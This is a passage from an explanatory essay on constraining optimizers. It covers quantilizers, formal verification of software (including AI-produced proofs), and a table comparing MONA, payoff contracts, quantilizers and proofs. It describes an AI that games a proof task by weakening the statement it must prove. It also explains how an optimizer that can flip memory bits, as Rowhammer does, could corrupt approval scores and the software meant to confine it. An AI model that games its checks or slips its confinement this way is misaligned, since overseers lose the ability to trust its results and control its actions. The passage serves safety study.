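The same limit applies to excellent actions and harmful ones. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play Move 37 about once in ten thousand times. A quantilizer that sampled from the top 1% of human moves would play it at most once in a hundred times, however highly it rated the move.

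### Proving a property for every input

We can prove without listing possible games that no chess player can have ten queens. Each player starts with one queen and eight pawns, and no move can increase a player's total number of queens and pawns, however strong the player is.

Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to software. Engineers write a specification of exactly what a program should do and a mathematical model of how it runs, and a proof checker confirms each step of the proof that the model meets the specification. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the program that controls a computer's other software). Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe its proof in *The proof is in the spec*. It shows that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires for every input. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked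 Proofs* (2026), the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

Such proofs take much less work with AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs built from these libraries. Claude proved that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. Inputs of that size have about 500 million bits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

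In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions. A computer checks the rest.

A proof covers only the property that someone chose to prove. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and EconoTimes notes that the 123 libraries may have other bugs. "Do what is good for the district" is also much harder to state precisely than "never write outside this block of memory", so designers are more likely to prove things about the software that confines an optimizer than about the optimizer's effects on people.

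Proofs can also become a proxy. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. In their example, researchers asked a program to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The program restricted x to whole numbers. Since 3^x is never 5 for a whole number x, the formalized claim had no counterexamples, and a proof checker would accept it.

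The description of the machine raises a similar problem. Anthropic's proofs use a model of a RISC-V processor, but the company acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for x86 processors, which are more common. That proof assumes a specific processor and no interference from outside the program. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) points out that descriptions of the processor and the operating system need separate checking, and that even well-known verified systems have had bugs.

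Rowhammer shows how a real machine can depart from its description. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in rows packed closely together. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported that repeatedly reading one row could disturb the charge in neighboring rows and change their bits. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, in some cases after about 139,000 accesses. The next year, researchers at Google used the effect to let an ordinary program take control of a Linux computer.

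In a standard model of memory, the contents of an address change only when something writes to it. Rowhammer adds an arrow from reading one row to the contents of another, much as Thompson's evolved circuit relied on cells that had no wired connection to its output. A proof based on the standard model is still valid but no longer describes the machine. An attacker can exploit this without finding a mistake in the proof or breaking any rule about which addresses a program may read.

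Engineers can add the new arrow to the model and prove, for example, that no program on the machine reads any row more than 100,000 times before the memory refreshes its charges. The safe number, however, comes from measurements of particular chips, and by 2020 researchers had found newer chips in which fewer than 10,000 accesses were enough to flip bits in nearby rows. Manufacturers also built in defenses that refresh rows at risk, but researchers found access patterns that got around them.

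### What each approach must know about the world

A single route, such as a farmer's bribe to the clerk who records deliveries, shows how differently these approaches work:

| Approach | What designers must know | Effect on the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | That approval doesn't depend on outcomes, and that the overseer can judge each step | Removes the incentive if the money comes later and the overseer disapproves, but not if the bribe pays at once |
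| Contract about payoffs | The range of possible payoffs, and that both sides will know the actual one | Removes the reward for false deliveries, but creates a reason to bribe whoever counts wild cobras |
| Quantilizer | How often the base behavior causes harm in similar conditions | Limits bribery to 1/q times its usual frequency |
| Formal proof | That the machine behaves as the model describes, and that the property is the right one | None if the clerk types false figures into a ledger program that works perfectly |

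None of these approaches requires anyone to have thought of the bribe. Designers who use MONA mostly need to know about their own training process, which they can inspect. A formal proof relies on claims about physical hardware, but engineers can test those claims, and many users share the same hardware. A quantilizer requires statistics about rare events, which may take millions of observations to collect. Contracts about payoffs require the most knowledge, because the parties need to be able to recognize a good outcome.

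Combining several approaches helps if their assumptions fail for different reasons. A quantilizer could choose among plans that an overseer has approved, while running inside software proven to confine it. But if all three safeguards run on the same computer, an optimizer that could change bits in that computer's memory might alter the approval score, the random choice of plan and the confining software. A single missing arrow in the hardware model could therefore undermine all three guarantees.
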